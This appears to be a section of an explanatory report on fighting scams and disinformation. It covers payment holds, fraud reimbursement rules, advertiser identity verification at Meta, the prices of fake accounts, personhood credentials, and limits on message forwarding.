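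The law also makes it an offence to supply or buy online accounts for crime, or to provide personal details for opening them (Sun, 2026, *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws*). Some members of parliament worried that innocent people could lose access to their accounts. The government replied that people under restriction will still be able to pay for daily expenses (AsiaOne, 2026, *Bank account holders restricted for suspected scam mule activities not prevented from*).

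The worry is reasonable because many mules are victims too, like the one in the Missouri case. A bank can stop the stolen money without judging whether the account's owner is guilty, but it should then give the owner a quick way to explain and get the account back.

### The cost of holding honest payments

Holds also delay honest payments. In Britain, Faster Payments carried 5,547.7 million payments in 2025, of which UK Finance counted 486,050 as fraudulent, or about one in 11,400.

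If a bank's rule caught half of the fraudulent payments and wrongly stopped 0.1 percent of the honest ones, it would hold about 243,000 fraudulent payments and 5.55 million honest ones in a year, or 23 honest payments for each fraud caught. Victims also sent fraudulent payments through other systems, and counting all 519,433 fraudulent payments would lower the ratio to 21.

The 5.55 million holds a year would average one wrongly delayed payment every ten years for each of Britain's roughly 55 million adults. But they would fall more often on people whose payments look unusual, such as those buying a house or sending money to relatives.

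The average fraudulent Faster Payment in 2025 was £948. Holding half of all fraudulent payments would protect about £230 million, or £42 for every legitimate payment delayed. The rule is worth having if the average delay costs customers and banks less than that. If victims insist on sending 40 percent of the held payments anyway, the break-even cost falls to £25. Most one-day delays probably cost much less, but a late house deposit could cost thousands.

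A bank can reduce the number of wrong holds by checking fewer payments. The first row of this table uses the British figures. The other rows assume that payments to new payees make up 10 percent of all payments and 90 percent of the fraud.

| Payments checked | Honest payments wrongly held | Share of all fraud caught | Honest payments held per fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | 50% | 23 |
| New payees only | 0.1% | 45% | 2.5 |
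| New payees only | 0.5% | 45% | 13 |

The last row is probably more realistic than the one above it, because an honest payment to a new payee looks more like fraud than a monthly rent payment does. Even so, the bank would delay far fewer customers and miss only slightly more fraud. But a scammer's account stops being new after the first payment, and romance scam victims usually pay many times, so the bank also needs a rule about how much a customer sends over time.

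Ignoring small payments would help too. Purchase scams, in which victims pay for goods that never arrive, accounted for half of the fraudulent payments in 2025 but only a fifth of the money.

In the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), 83 percent of British adults said they would accept slight delays if these kept their payments secure and protected them from fraud. The question's wording included this protection but not how many honest payments a bank would delay, so support might be lower among people who have just had a payment stopped.

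### Britain's reimbursement rule

If a payment hold doesn't keep the money from the criminal, liability rules determine who bears the loss. Since October 7, 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. Firms can refuse a claim if the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, but the negligence exception doesn't apply to vulnerable customers. They may also deduct up to £100 from each claim.

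The rule covers individuals, charities and very small businesses for payments of up to £85,000 between British accounts. Victims have to claim within 13 months. A firm of Corran's size would probably be too big to qualify.

Firms reimbursed 88 percent of the losses the rule covered in its first year. Across all APP fraud, including cases outside the rule, victims got back 61 percent of their money in 2025, up from 56 percent in 2024. The share was 78 percent for purchase scams and 48 percent for investment scams, where more of the losses probably fall outside the rule's limits on amount and time.

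Of 506 people in the regulator's survey who said they had lost money to APP fraud since November 2024, 39 percent had got all of it back and 39 percent had got nothing. Much of the gap between these results and the 88 percent comes from people who never claimed. Just over a quarter hadn't reported the fraud to anyone, and about half of those without a refund hadn't tried to get one, most often because they didn't know it was possible. Most victims had also lost less than £200, so the £100 deduction can leave little to claim.

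Authorised push payment (APP) fraud losses rose 19 percent in 2025, to £576.4 million, even though the rule was in force all year. The whole increase came from malicious payee fraud.

### Liability in Singapore, Australia and the European Union

Other governments have divided the losses differently:

| Jurisdiction | Scams covered | Banks | Phone companies | Online platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
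| Britain | Most APP fraud between British accounts | Refund the victim, half each | Pay nothing | Pay nothing |
| Singapore | Phishing in which the criminal makes the payment | Pay if they failed a listed duty | Pay if they failed a listed duty and the bank did not | Pay nothing to victims |
| Australia | Scams in general | Pay if they failed their duties | Pay if they failed their duties | Pay if they failed their duties |
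| European Union | Mainly scams in which criminals pose as the victim's bank | Refund the victim | No general duty to refund | Repay the bank if they knew of fraudulent content and left it up |

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework has been in force since December 2024. Among other duties, banks must send alerts about outgoing payments and run a 24-hour line for reporting fraud, and the regulator later added a duty to detect the rapid draining of accounts. Phone companies must block messages from unregistered sender names. If the bank failed a duty, it bears the loss. If only the phone company failed, the phone company pays, and if both met all their duties, the victim gets nothing.

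The framework leaves out most scams because it does not cover payments that customers authorized. Singapore's government relies on other tools for those scams, including the holds, the codes for platforms and the fines for breaking the codes.

Australia passed its Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It requires firms in the industries the government designates, starting with banks, phone companies and online platforms, to take reasonable steps against scams. A victim can seek compensation from any firm that failed to do so, and several firms can share liability. Victims have no automatic right to a refund, so they depend on a complaints body or court to find that a firm fell short.

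EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on new payment rules, which will apply after a transition period. Banks that lack adequate fraud prevention will have to compensate defrauded customers. Unusually, a bank that refunds a victim will also be able to recover the money from a platform that was told about the fraudulent advertisement and left it up.

### Whether liability prevents fraud

The case for making banks refund fraud victims is that banks can do more to prevent fraud than their customers can. Suppose software costing £3 million a year would stop £10 million of fraud. If victims bear the losses, a bank that buys the software spends £3 million and gains only some goodwill. If banks refund 88 percent of losses and the sending bank pays half of that, the software saves the sending bank £4.4 million and is worth buying.

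Splitting refunds between the sending and receiving banks weakens the sending bank's incentive to prevent fraud. At £6 million, the software would still prevent more fraud than it costs, but the sending bank wouldn't buy it because its share of the savings would be less than the price. Making the sending bank pay the whole refund would fix that, but the receiving bank would then have no financial reason to look for money mules. The receiving bank can see that an account opened last week has had payments from twelve strangers, but the sending bank can't.

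Critics object that refunds only move the loss, because the criminal keeps the money and banks can recover the cost from all their customers. UK Finance, which represents the banks that pay, similarly argues that reimbursement "is not stopping the fraud". At face value, the rise in 2025 losses supports that view. But UK Finance records a loss only when the fraud is confirmed, so many of the scams behind the 2025 figures probably began earlier, possibly before the rule took effect. UK Finance doubts that this delay explains the whole rise, and the figures don't show how much fraud the rule prevented.

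Criminals can also move to payments that the rule doesn't cover. APP losses on international payments rose 40 percent in 2025, twice the rate for Faster Payments. This fits the idea that banks put more effort into the payments they have to refund, but international losses had already nearly doubled the year before.

Another objection is that people who expect a refund will be careless, and the 2025 figures on this are mixed. Losses from personal accounts rose 26 percent while losses from business accounts, which the rule mostly doesn't protect, fell 11 percent. But the number of cases rose less for personal accounts (7 percent) than for businesses (13 percent). The rule can also only make people careless if they know about it, and only 23 percent of adults in the regulator's survey thought they had heard of it. In the same survey, 27 percent were confident of a refund if they sent money to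 a fraudster. Carelessness could become a bigger problem as awareness grows, or if scammers begin telling hesitant victims that the bank will refund them.

Liability can also make banks too cautious. A bank that has to refund fraud victims saves money by holding a doubtful payment, while the customer bears most of the inconvenience if the payment was legitimate. British law offsets this a little by requiring banks to cover interest and charges that a customer incurs because of a hold.

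Whether refunds should depend on a bank failing in a duty is harder to settle. With a list of duties, as in Singapore, banks know exactly what to build and a regulator can check that they have built it. But a bank that has completed the list gains nothing by doing more, and the list can become outdated as criminals change their methods. Under Britain's rule, banks benefit from any measure that reduces fraud, including ones no regulator has thought of, and victims don't have to prove that the bank made a mistake. Singapore's losses fell without such a rule, so it isn't necessary for progress, although Singapore's police have powers over accounts that a bank's fraud team lacks.

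Neither Britain nor Singapore makes online platforms pay victims, even though many scams start on them. According to UK Finance, 66 percent of British APP cases in 2025 began online, accounting for 32 percent of losses, and 17 percent began through phone networks, accounting for 28 percent. A platform that carries a fraudulent advertisement earns the fee and, under the refund rule, pays nothing when a reader loses money. The bank sees the victim only at the moment of payment, when the scammer may already have spent weeks gaining their trust.

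## Identity checks for advertisers and account holders

A platform can act when a scammer pays for his first advertisement, weeks before the bank does. In 2025, he could open an account to advertise on Facebook or Instagram with just an email address or phone number, and a name and birth date that nobody checked. If the platform banned him, he could sign up again under another name.

An identity check ties a ban to a person or company. The platform asks for official documents, records who supplied them and rejects that person or company if they try to return after a ban. A banned scammer then has to buy, steal or rent someone else's identity, however good their advertisements are. An honest advertiser needs only one identity and already has it, so this check, unlike the email puzzles, burdens attackers more than honest users.

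### Why Meta didn't verify everyone

In late 2025, Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of the news agency Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The series won a Pulitzer Prize, and the prize organization has reprinted it.

Meta projected that 10.1 percent of its 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. The company later called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", and a representative put real scams at perhaps 3 to 4 percent, according to The Media Leader. In a 2022 analysis, Meta found that 70 percent of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. It banned advertisers only when its software was at least 95 percent certain of fraud. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more to win ad auctions, which made scams less profitable but also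 earned Meta more from each scam ad it still sold.

Meta's staff thought the company could start verifying all advertisers in any country within six weeks. They estimated that doing so everywhere would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking advertisers who didn't verify could cost up to 4.8 percent of revenue. On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that would be $7.9 billion. Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it.

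The 4.8 percent figure also suggests how effective verification could be. If prohibited ads brought in 10.1 percent of revenue, more than half of that money would have kept coming from advertisers who passed the check. If the true share was 3 to 4 percent, verification could in principle have removed nearly all of it, though some of the lost revenue would have come from honest firms that never sent their documents.

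Google began working toward verifying all its advertisers in 2020 and had verified more than 90 percent by 2025. That April, Meta staff who had reviewed online forums for fraudsters concluded it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google. Verification may be one reason, but it hasn't kept scammers off Google. In 2024 Google permanently suspended 700,000 advertisers for impersonating public figures, according to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*.

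### Taiwan's rule and its results

Taiwan passed a law in 2023 that required platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. Regulators weren't satisfied with Meta's response and extended the requirement to all advertisers in 2024. According to a Reuters article reprinted in Carrier Management, Meta's staff wrote that the company would face a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. They calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan, and that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta complied before the deadline. Taiwan fined it only about $590,000 in 2025, for four violations, so the threat of large fines probably mattered far more than the actual fines.

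Meta's tests in the countries that required advertiser verification found that it immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29 percent. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reported much larger drops, with investment scam ads falling 96 percent over about a year and ads impersonating other people falling 94 percent.

Most of the gap probably comes from differences in what Meta and the ministry measured. Meta measured the immediate effect of one rule on scam ads in general. The ministry counted two categories that it had targeted, in a year when it also began scanning Meta's ads with its own AI system, opened a portal for public reports and worked with companies to find scams. Some scammers may also have switched to other kinds of ads, which would lower the ministry's two counts without lowering the total number of scam ads.

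Another of Meta's findings suggests that verification alone couldn't have cut scam ads by 96 percent. Unverified advertisers in Taiwan had produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. If that ratio refers to totals, blocking every unverified advertiser would have removed two-thirds of the problematic advertising, or less if some of those advertisers then managed to verify. The ratio may have been higher for investment scams, but the 29 percent figure is probably closer to the effect of verification alone, while the ministry's figures are probably closer to the effect of all its measures together.

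Regulators' counts of scam ads can also depend on which ads they check. When Meta feared that Japan would require verification, its staff worked out which keywords people in Japan used to find scams in its public ad library. They repeatedly ran those searches and deleted the fraudulent ads that came up. Meta says this is legitimate because deleting an ad from the library also removes it from the platform. But the practice removes the ads a regulator would find and leaves others in place. Nobody has shown that this affected Taiwan's figures, and a regulator could avoid the problem by checking a random sample of ads.

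### Blocked ads in other countries

Advertisers on Meta can choose several countries for one campaign. Suppose a fake investment firm sets a budget of $1,000 a day for Taiwan, Thailand and Brazil. If Taiwan's rule blocks the ads there, Meta's system can spend the whole $1,000 in the other two countries without any effort from the scammer.

After Taiwan's rule took effect, Meta's staff found that much of the lost revenue came back because the same ads ran elsewhere. One analyst noted, "This would go for harm as well." The 29 percent fall in scam ads therefore applies to the countries with the rule, and the worldwide fall must have been smaller. The staff concluded that verification would mostly move scams elsewhere unless Meta enforced it globally.

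A worldwide verification rule at Meta would not cover other platforms. The nonprofit Check My Ads says scam advertisers move from one platform to the next because platforms have no common verification process (*Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams*, 2026). It wants laws requiring every platform to verify advertisers before their ads run.

### Meta's reply and its new target

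Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside tools with a larger effect. He denied that the company had tried to stall regulators and said user reports of scams had halved in a year.

The company has since expanded verification. Meta (2026) announced in March that verified advertisers would account for 90 percent of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70 percent. The rest would come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. In November a Meta policy director for Türkiye and Azerbaijan said that 50 percent of the company's advertisers were verified, according to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026). Even if that figure is worldwide, it is consistent with the revenue target, since a few large advertisers supply much of the revenue. But a scammer who has just lost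 an account usually starts again as a small advertiser, so the share of advertisers verified matters more for stopping scams than the share of revenue.

The exemption for low-risk businesses also makes the defense depend partly on the attacker's skill. Meta has to judge which advertisers look risky, and a scammer with a good model can create a convincing fake ice cream shop, with photographs, reviews and a year of posts. Verifying every advertiser would prevent scammers from avoiding the check this way.

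On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large platforms. It said Meta had failed to introduce measures to detect fake accounts that posted scam ads in bulk, often automatically, and suggested verifying advertisers as one remedy (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Stone, responding for Meta, rejected the findings and said the company had removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92 percent of them before anyone reported them (Markovic, *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads*, 2026). These figures don't measure how many scam ads Meta missed or how many of the advertisers came back.

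The Commission can fine Meta up to 6 percent of its worldwide revenue, or $9.9 billion based on 2024 figures. That is almost exactly the $2 billion cost of verification plus the largest expected loss of revenue. However, the revenue loss would recur every year, and few fines reach the maximum. Taiwan's fines gave Meta a much stronger reason to act because they would have exceeded everything it earned there.

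### Resellers with protected accounts

Verification fails if the platform checks the wrong party. Meta sells most of its advertising in China through 11 large agencies. These agencies share their accounts with smaller agencies, which sell access to advertisers Meta never deals with. When Meta's software flags an ad from one of the large agencies' accounts, the ad stays up until an employee reviews it, which can take days. In a sample of 800 accounts that ran $28 million of prohibited ads in a month, more than 75 percent of the spending came from accounts with this protection.

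Horwitz tested the system in November 2025 with ads that offered a return of 10 percent a week. He told three agencies that he intended to break Meta's rules, and all three took him on for a signup fee of $30 or less, paid in cryptocurrency, plus a commission. The ads ran for a week in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, reached more than 20,000 users and drew over three dozen inquiries. He told the people who inquired that he was a reporter.

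Meta's system didn't let him choose Taiwan or Singapore, where the law requires verification. This suggests that the check can work even when the advertiser comes through a reseller, if it applies to the ad and not just the agency's account. Meta has such rules in Thailand, where advertisers that meet its risk criteria must verify who benefits from an ad and who pays for it (Hyde-Carter (2025), in *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand*). Under such rules, a scammer has to find a person or company willing to be named.

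Some people will help others get around identity checks for money. Someone using the official WhatsApp account of one of the agencies offered Horwitz $500 to help create fake American accounts. Advertisers can also hide behind companies. Beijing Tengze Technology was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers even though more than half of its ads broke the rules on deception. Reuters visited its registered address and found no headquarters there. Its majority owner also controlled other companies that advertised on Facebook, so he could have kept advertising through them if Meta had banned one. A platform therefore needs to record the people behind a company and apply any ban to all their businesses.

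### The price of a fake account

Most platforms check ordinary users only by texting a code to a phone number. Sellers with racks of SIM cards receive these codes for customers who want fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduces the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of such codes in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

The table combines average prices for the year to July 2025 from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* with the invented scam from earlier, in which a scammer using AI made 55 cents per contact when banks stopped 90 percent of payments. The table assumes that the platform closes each account after 50 contacts. The last two rows use the lowest price Gressel and colleagues heard about for a stolen or purchased ID.

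| What the scammer buys | Price | Account cost per contact | Profit per contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Russian number | $0.08 | $0.002 | $0.55 |
| Code, British number | $0.10 | $0.002 | $0.55 |
| Code, American number | $0.26 | $0.005 | $0.54 |
| Code, Australian number | $3.24 | $0.06 | $0.49 |
| Code, Japanese number | $4.93 | $0.10 | $0.45 |
| An ID for each account | $70 | $1.40 | −$0.85 |
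| One ID for ten accounts | $70 | $0.14 | $0.41 |

An account has to cost more than $27.50 to make this scam unprofitable. Phone codes cost far less than that, but an identity check can raise the cost enough if the platform limits how many accounts each identity can open. *Identity Amortization* (2026) applies the same idea to phone numbers, using older prices for Google accounts. A SIM card cost up to 42 cents and a single code 14 cents. If one SIM card can verify five accounts, the cost falls to about 8 cents per account, so a platform that used the price of a SIM card as the cost of a fake account would overestimate it fivefold.

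Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices of verification codes in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID to buy them. Britain and the United States let people buy prepaid cards without ID, and codes there cost almost as little as in Russia. But Russia also requires ID for SIM cards, so the rule seems to raise prices only where sellers can't easily evade it. Limiting the number of cards per person, such as Singapore's limit of ten postpaid cards, probably helps because a SIM farm needs thousands.

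Platforms can also raise the price of fake accounts themselves. With an American number, a verification code costs about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X, according to Particle.news' *Cambridge Index Reveals Pennies‑Per‑Number SMS Market Enabling Fake Accounts*. The same American SIM rules apply to both, and the researchers think the difference reflects stricter vetting by messaging apps.

Prices for Telegram and WhatsApp codes rose by an average of about 12 percent in the month before national elections, probably because influence operations were buying them. A rise of that size would increase the Westhaven team's cost of verifying 300 invented parents and nurses only from $30, at the British price, to about $34.

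The codes provide only empty accounts, and established ones cost far more. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 marketplaces at a median price of $120. The total asking price was over $64 million, an average of about $1,700 per account, so a few accounts must have been very expensive.

### AI agents and forged documents at sign-up

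An AI agent can buy a phone verification code from a seller's website and enter it, so opening an account may soon require almost no human work. The scammer still has to pay for the phone number or the identity.

Advertising platforms, like banks, risk being shown forged documents. Consultants Meta hired to study its Chinese business found people using AI to make fake papers in case Meta asked for them. Platforms and banks can avoid judging whether papers are genuine by checking with the issuing agency or accepting digital wallets.

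Facebook's free "Verified" badge, introduced in July 2026, can seem like a stronger check than it is. The user records a short video selfie, and Facebook compares it with the existing profile photos, according to The News International's *Why is Meta giving millions of Facebook users a free verification badge?* (2026). A scammer who invents a face can supply both the photos and the video, so a match proves little unless Facebook can also tell that a real person made the recording. *Meta’s new “Facebook Verified” badge* (Babbs and Stewardson, 2026) argues that the badge falls short and that the British regulator Ofcom should set standards for such schemes.

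Attackers can avoid sign-up by taking over a genuine account. In October 2024 someone hacked the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force and used it to recommend a cryptocurrency scheme. A former army officer who had worked with her lost C$40,000. She estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account down, by which time at least four other colleagues had lost money. Verifying her identity when she joined would have made the scam more convincing, though a passkey might have kept the hacker out.

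### Proving that an account belongs to one person

For most purposes, a platform needs to know that 300 accounts claiming to be worried parents belong to 300 different people, not what their names are. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024) proposed a way for users to prove they are different people without revealing who they are. An organization such as a government would give each person at most one credential, and nobody could use it to connect that person's activity on different websites.

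One way to build this takes four steps:

1. The issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, for example by examining a passport in person.
2. The applicant's phone creates a secret number, and the issuer signs it without seeing it.
3. When the person joins a platform, the phone uses the secret to calculate a pseudonym for that platform. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical proof that the issuer signed the secret and that reveals nothing else.
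4. The platform checks the proof and whether anyone has already registered under that pseudonym.

The pseudonym comes from a one-way function *H*, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse:

pseudonym = H(secret, platform's name)

A person always gets the same pseudonym on a given platform, so a banned user can't return with a new one. The pseudonym depends on the platform's name, so the same person gets an unrelated one on another platform, and even the issuer can't match the two. An advertising platform would usually need more than a pseudonym because someone has to be answerable for the ads, so a wallet that passes on a verified name suits it better.

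The credential's security doesn't depend on how well an attacker writes or speaks, but it has other weaknesses. A dishonest government could issue credentials to 50,000 invented citizens and use them for propaganda. If a platform accepts five issuers, one person may be able to get five credentials. Anyone who broke an issuer's signature scheme could forge an unlimited number of credentials, so issuers should not rely on the algorithms that the December 2026 findings put in doubt.

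People may also lend or sell their credentials. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a client who paid workers on a website for small online jobs $251.90 to create 2,290 YouTube accounts, or 11 cents each. Real people opened the accounts, so software that looks for one person creating many accounts wouldn't have caught them. A credential should cost more to rent, because the lender would lose access to the platform if the renter got banned, though someone who has never wanted a YouTube account would lose nothing.

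Adler and colleagues suggest making credentials expire and asking holders to authenticate again periodically. Someone who rents a credential then has to keep paying its owner or keep the owner close by. But frequent checks annoy honest users, and a thief could exploit the process that lets people recover a credential after their phone breaks. The credential limits how many accounts one person controls, but a genuine holder can still let AI write every post.

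No large platform requires such credentials for ordinary accounts. The European Commission has developed a blueprint for an age verification app that protects privacy, according to The Paypers' *EU finds Meta in breach of DSA over minor access failures*. Proving that a user is old enough is easier because it doesn't require stopping the same adult from signing up twice.

### Anonymity and people without papers

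Identity checks can endanger people who have good reasons to hide their names. A dissident may face prison if the government can demand a platform's records, and even in a democracy, hackers can steal them. South Korea began requiring large websites to verify their users' identities in 2007. In 2011 hackers took the personal data of about 35 million users of one company's services. The next year the Constitutional Court struck the rule down, finding that it had not clearly reduced illegal posts and that users had moved to foreign sites. Rules requiring ID for SIM cards carry a similar risk because they let the authorities connect a phone to its owner.

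Face checks create a record of the user's face, which the user can't change if the record leaks. MediaPost's *Facebook Launches Free Anti-Fraud Badge* (2026) notes privacy concerns about facial recognition at Meta. Personhood credentials would expose much less, because the platform would never learn the user's name. But a government that issues them could refuse one to a critic, and that refusal would matter much more if every website required a credential.

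Identity checks also exclude people who lack accepted documents. The World Bank estimates that around 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Others, such as refugees, may have documents that a platform doesn't recognize. Accepting several issuers, including charities that know these people, would let more of them in, but it would also give attackers more issuers to deceive or corrupt.

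Identity checks have much smaller drawbacks for advertisers than for ordinary account holders. Far fewer people buy ads than use social media, most of them are businesses with registration papers, and they are paying to show a message to strangers. The main exceptions are groups such as opposition movements. Since 2018 Facebook has required political advertisers in the United States to prove their identity and has shown users their names and locations. Doing the same in a country that jails critics could put advertisers in danger. A platform could reduce the danger by checking these advertisers without publishing their names, though the government might still demand its records.

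Requiring every user to verify a legal name would be a worse tradeoff. The Westhaven team could still rent identities at a higher price, and a nurse who knew the hospital wasn't closing might stay silent if her employer could find out who had posted. A platform could instead let her post without identification and require it only from people who buy ads or run pages with large audiences. The team would keep its 300 cheap accounts but would have to build their audience without buying ads.

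## Limits on the spread of disinformation

However many articles the Westhaven team writes about the hospital, they matter only if voters see them. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that attention and distribution limit disinformation far more than the supply of false content does, and that fears about generative AI are therefore overblown. If they are right, defenders should focus on how posts and messages spread, because a better text generator would not defeat that defense.

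### The argument from attention

People worry that AI will make false content more plentiful, more convincing and more personal.

Producing more false stories would expose more people to them only if people wanted more than they can already find. False stories are free and abundant, yet the average internet user sees very few of them. A small, active group, mostly strong partisans and people who distrust institutions, accounts for most of the consumption. AI doesn't increase that group's demand for false stories or the time anyone has to read them.

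Even if AI made false stories more convincing, most people would not see them, because they get their news from a few mainstream outlets. AI also helps those outlets. Since reliable content is so much more common, the appeal of false content would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content for AI to benefit false content more overall.

AI can tailor a story's text to each reader, but it doesn't improve the systems that deliver the story. Simon, Altay and Mercier think the main difficulty is still reaching people.

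Their evidence came mostly from rich democracies with strong news media, and they said the effects could be worse elsewhere. They also set aside as speculative the possibility that chatbots might form relationships with many people and then feed them falsehoods. Models can now do this, so leaving it out is the most serious gap in the argument.

### Elections from 2024 to 2026

Evidence from the 2024 elections mostly fits the argument. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concludes that traditional sources of influence overshadowed AI that year. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the major elections, although that figure includes only content that someone recognized as AI-generated.

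In the most disruptive case of 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December. Declassified intelligence documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and one user who had paid influencers $381,000. Who organized which part is still disputed, but the campaign depended on distribution through accounts and paid promotion, and someone could have run it without AI.

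By 2026 AI content had become common in American political advertising. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads, found 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Most of that money, about $620,000 per ad, probably paid for airtime, since a model can make a short video for very little. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) reports that most of the ads came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes. Campaigns with money for airtime can put AI content in front of millions of people, but a covert team has to find its audience some other way.

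Covert disinformation operations have usually failed to spread widely. In 2016, 1 percent of Twitter users accounted for 70 percent of exposures to posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. In May 2024, OpenAI rated five operations that had used its models, and none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (content that stays in one community on one platform) to 6 (content that provokes a policy response or violence). The Chinese campaigns that OpenAI described in 2026 also drew little engagement.

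These figures cover only exposed operations, and clumsy ones are easier to expose. Engagement also measures only part of the possible harm. Simon thinks AI is unlikely to swing elections soon, but warns in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that it could steadily erode trust in institutions.

Better writing can help disinformation get published. In a case from October 2026, Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). Some outlets published stories because their editors judged the writing, which read like real journalism. An editor who checked whether the reporter existed would have stopped the stories however well they were written.

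A video that was probably AI-generated and had links to Russia falsely accused James Talarico, a US Senate nominee in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate can therefore receive a false story that nobody shared with her. The amount of disinformation published matters more when it reaches people this way, because a program that collects web pages doesn't run out of attention as a voter does. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers, apparently so that AI models will learn from them. Limits on sharing don't prevent this, so the companies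 that run chatbots would have to check who is behind a source before repeating it.

### Forwarding limits

WhatsApp encrypts messages, so the company can't read them and remove false ones. But the app can count how often people have passed a message on. In January 2019 WhatsApp cut the number of chats to which a user could forward a message at once from 20 to five worldwide. In April 2020 it set a limit of one chat at a time for messages that had already been through five or more forwards. Later that month, the company reported that the number of these highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70 percent.

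A short formula explains why a limit can stop some messages and only slow others:

New forwarders per forwarder = L × n × p

Here *L* is the number of groups each person forwards the message to, *n* is the number of people in each group, and *p* is the share of them who forward it again. The message keeps spreading if the result is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The table assumes that each group has 100 people, that no groups share members, and that everyone who forwards the message uses the full limit.

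| Share who forward it | Limit of 20 | Limit of 5 | Limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 in 250 | 8 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A limit of five stops only the least interesting of these messages, and a limit of one stops all but the most exciting.

De Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, reached a similar result with real networks. They joined thousands of public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around the elections of 2018 and 2019, mapped which groups shared members, and simulated a message spreading among them. The paper reports in one place that a forwarding limit of five groups slowed the spread tenfold compared with a limit of 256, and in another that it slowed it up to 100-fold. But a sufficiently viral message still reached the whole network. When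 they used real data on how fast images spread, 60 percent of users in the Indian groups saw the message within 200 minutes, even with a limit of five. In Indonesia, it took more than two weeks to reach 80 percent.

They suggested using the delay to switch off forwarding for a particular message or for suspicious users, especially around elections. In Westhaven, a delay of several days would give the council time to publish the hospital's contract before most people heard the rumor.

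The simulation covered only public groups and predates the one-chat limit. The 70 percent fall is field evidence for that stricter limit, but the figure comes from the company. It compares two periods without a control group, in the first weeks of the pandemic, when people's habits were changing fast. The figure also includes both true and false messages and excludes text that people copied and pasted.

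The limit divides a message's spread by the same amount however good the content is, but better content can still make the difference between a message dying out and spreading. If AI makes a story three times as likely to be forwarded, every number in the table triples. Under a limit of five, the number rises from 0.5, at which the message would have died out, to 1.5, at which it spreads. The Westhaven team could also have 300 accounts send 300 rewordings, each of which starts with a forward count of zero.

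### Prompts before sharing

A platform can also ask people to think before they share. In 2020 Twitter began asking users who were about to share an article they hadn't opened whether they wanted to read it first. It reported that people who saw the prompt opened articles 40 percent more often, and that some then decided not to share.

Other prompts draw attention to accuracy. In the largest field test, published in 2024, Hause Lin and colleagues used advertisements to remind people to consider whether news was accurate. The Facebook trial included about 33 million users. Among those who had shared misinformation the week before, the reminder cut the chance of sharing more in the next hour by 2.6 percent. On Twitter, several reminders a day for more than a week cut it by 3.7 to 6.3 percent. These effects are small, but reminders cost so little that a platform may still find them worthwhile.

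An accuracy prompt works only if people can recognize a false story once they think about it, so it becomes less effective as fakes improve. A parent who stops to consider a flawless fake recording of the mayor may become more confident that it is real. Adding a step before sharing can reduce the spread of a story even when people can't tell that it is false. In October 2020 Twitter changed its retweet button to first invite users to add a comment, and total sharing fell by 20 percent, regardless of the quality of the posts.

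Facebook tested a much stronger measure during the 2020 American election. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting users to feeds with no reshared posts for three months. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. They also clicked and reacted less and knew less about current events. Their political attitudes did not measurably change, which weakens the case for cutting reshares to protect opinions. However, changing the feeds of one group can't show what would happen if a whole country's feeds changed.

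### Changing what platforms reward

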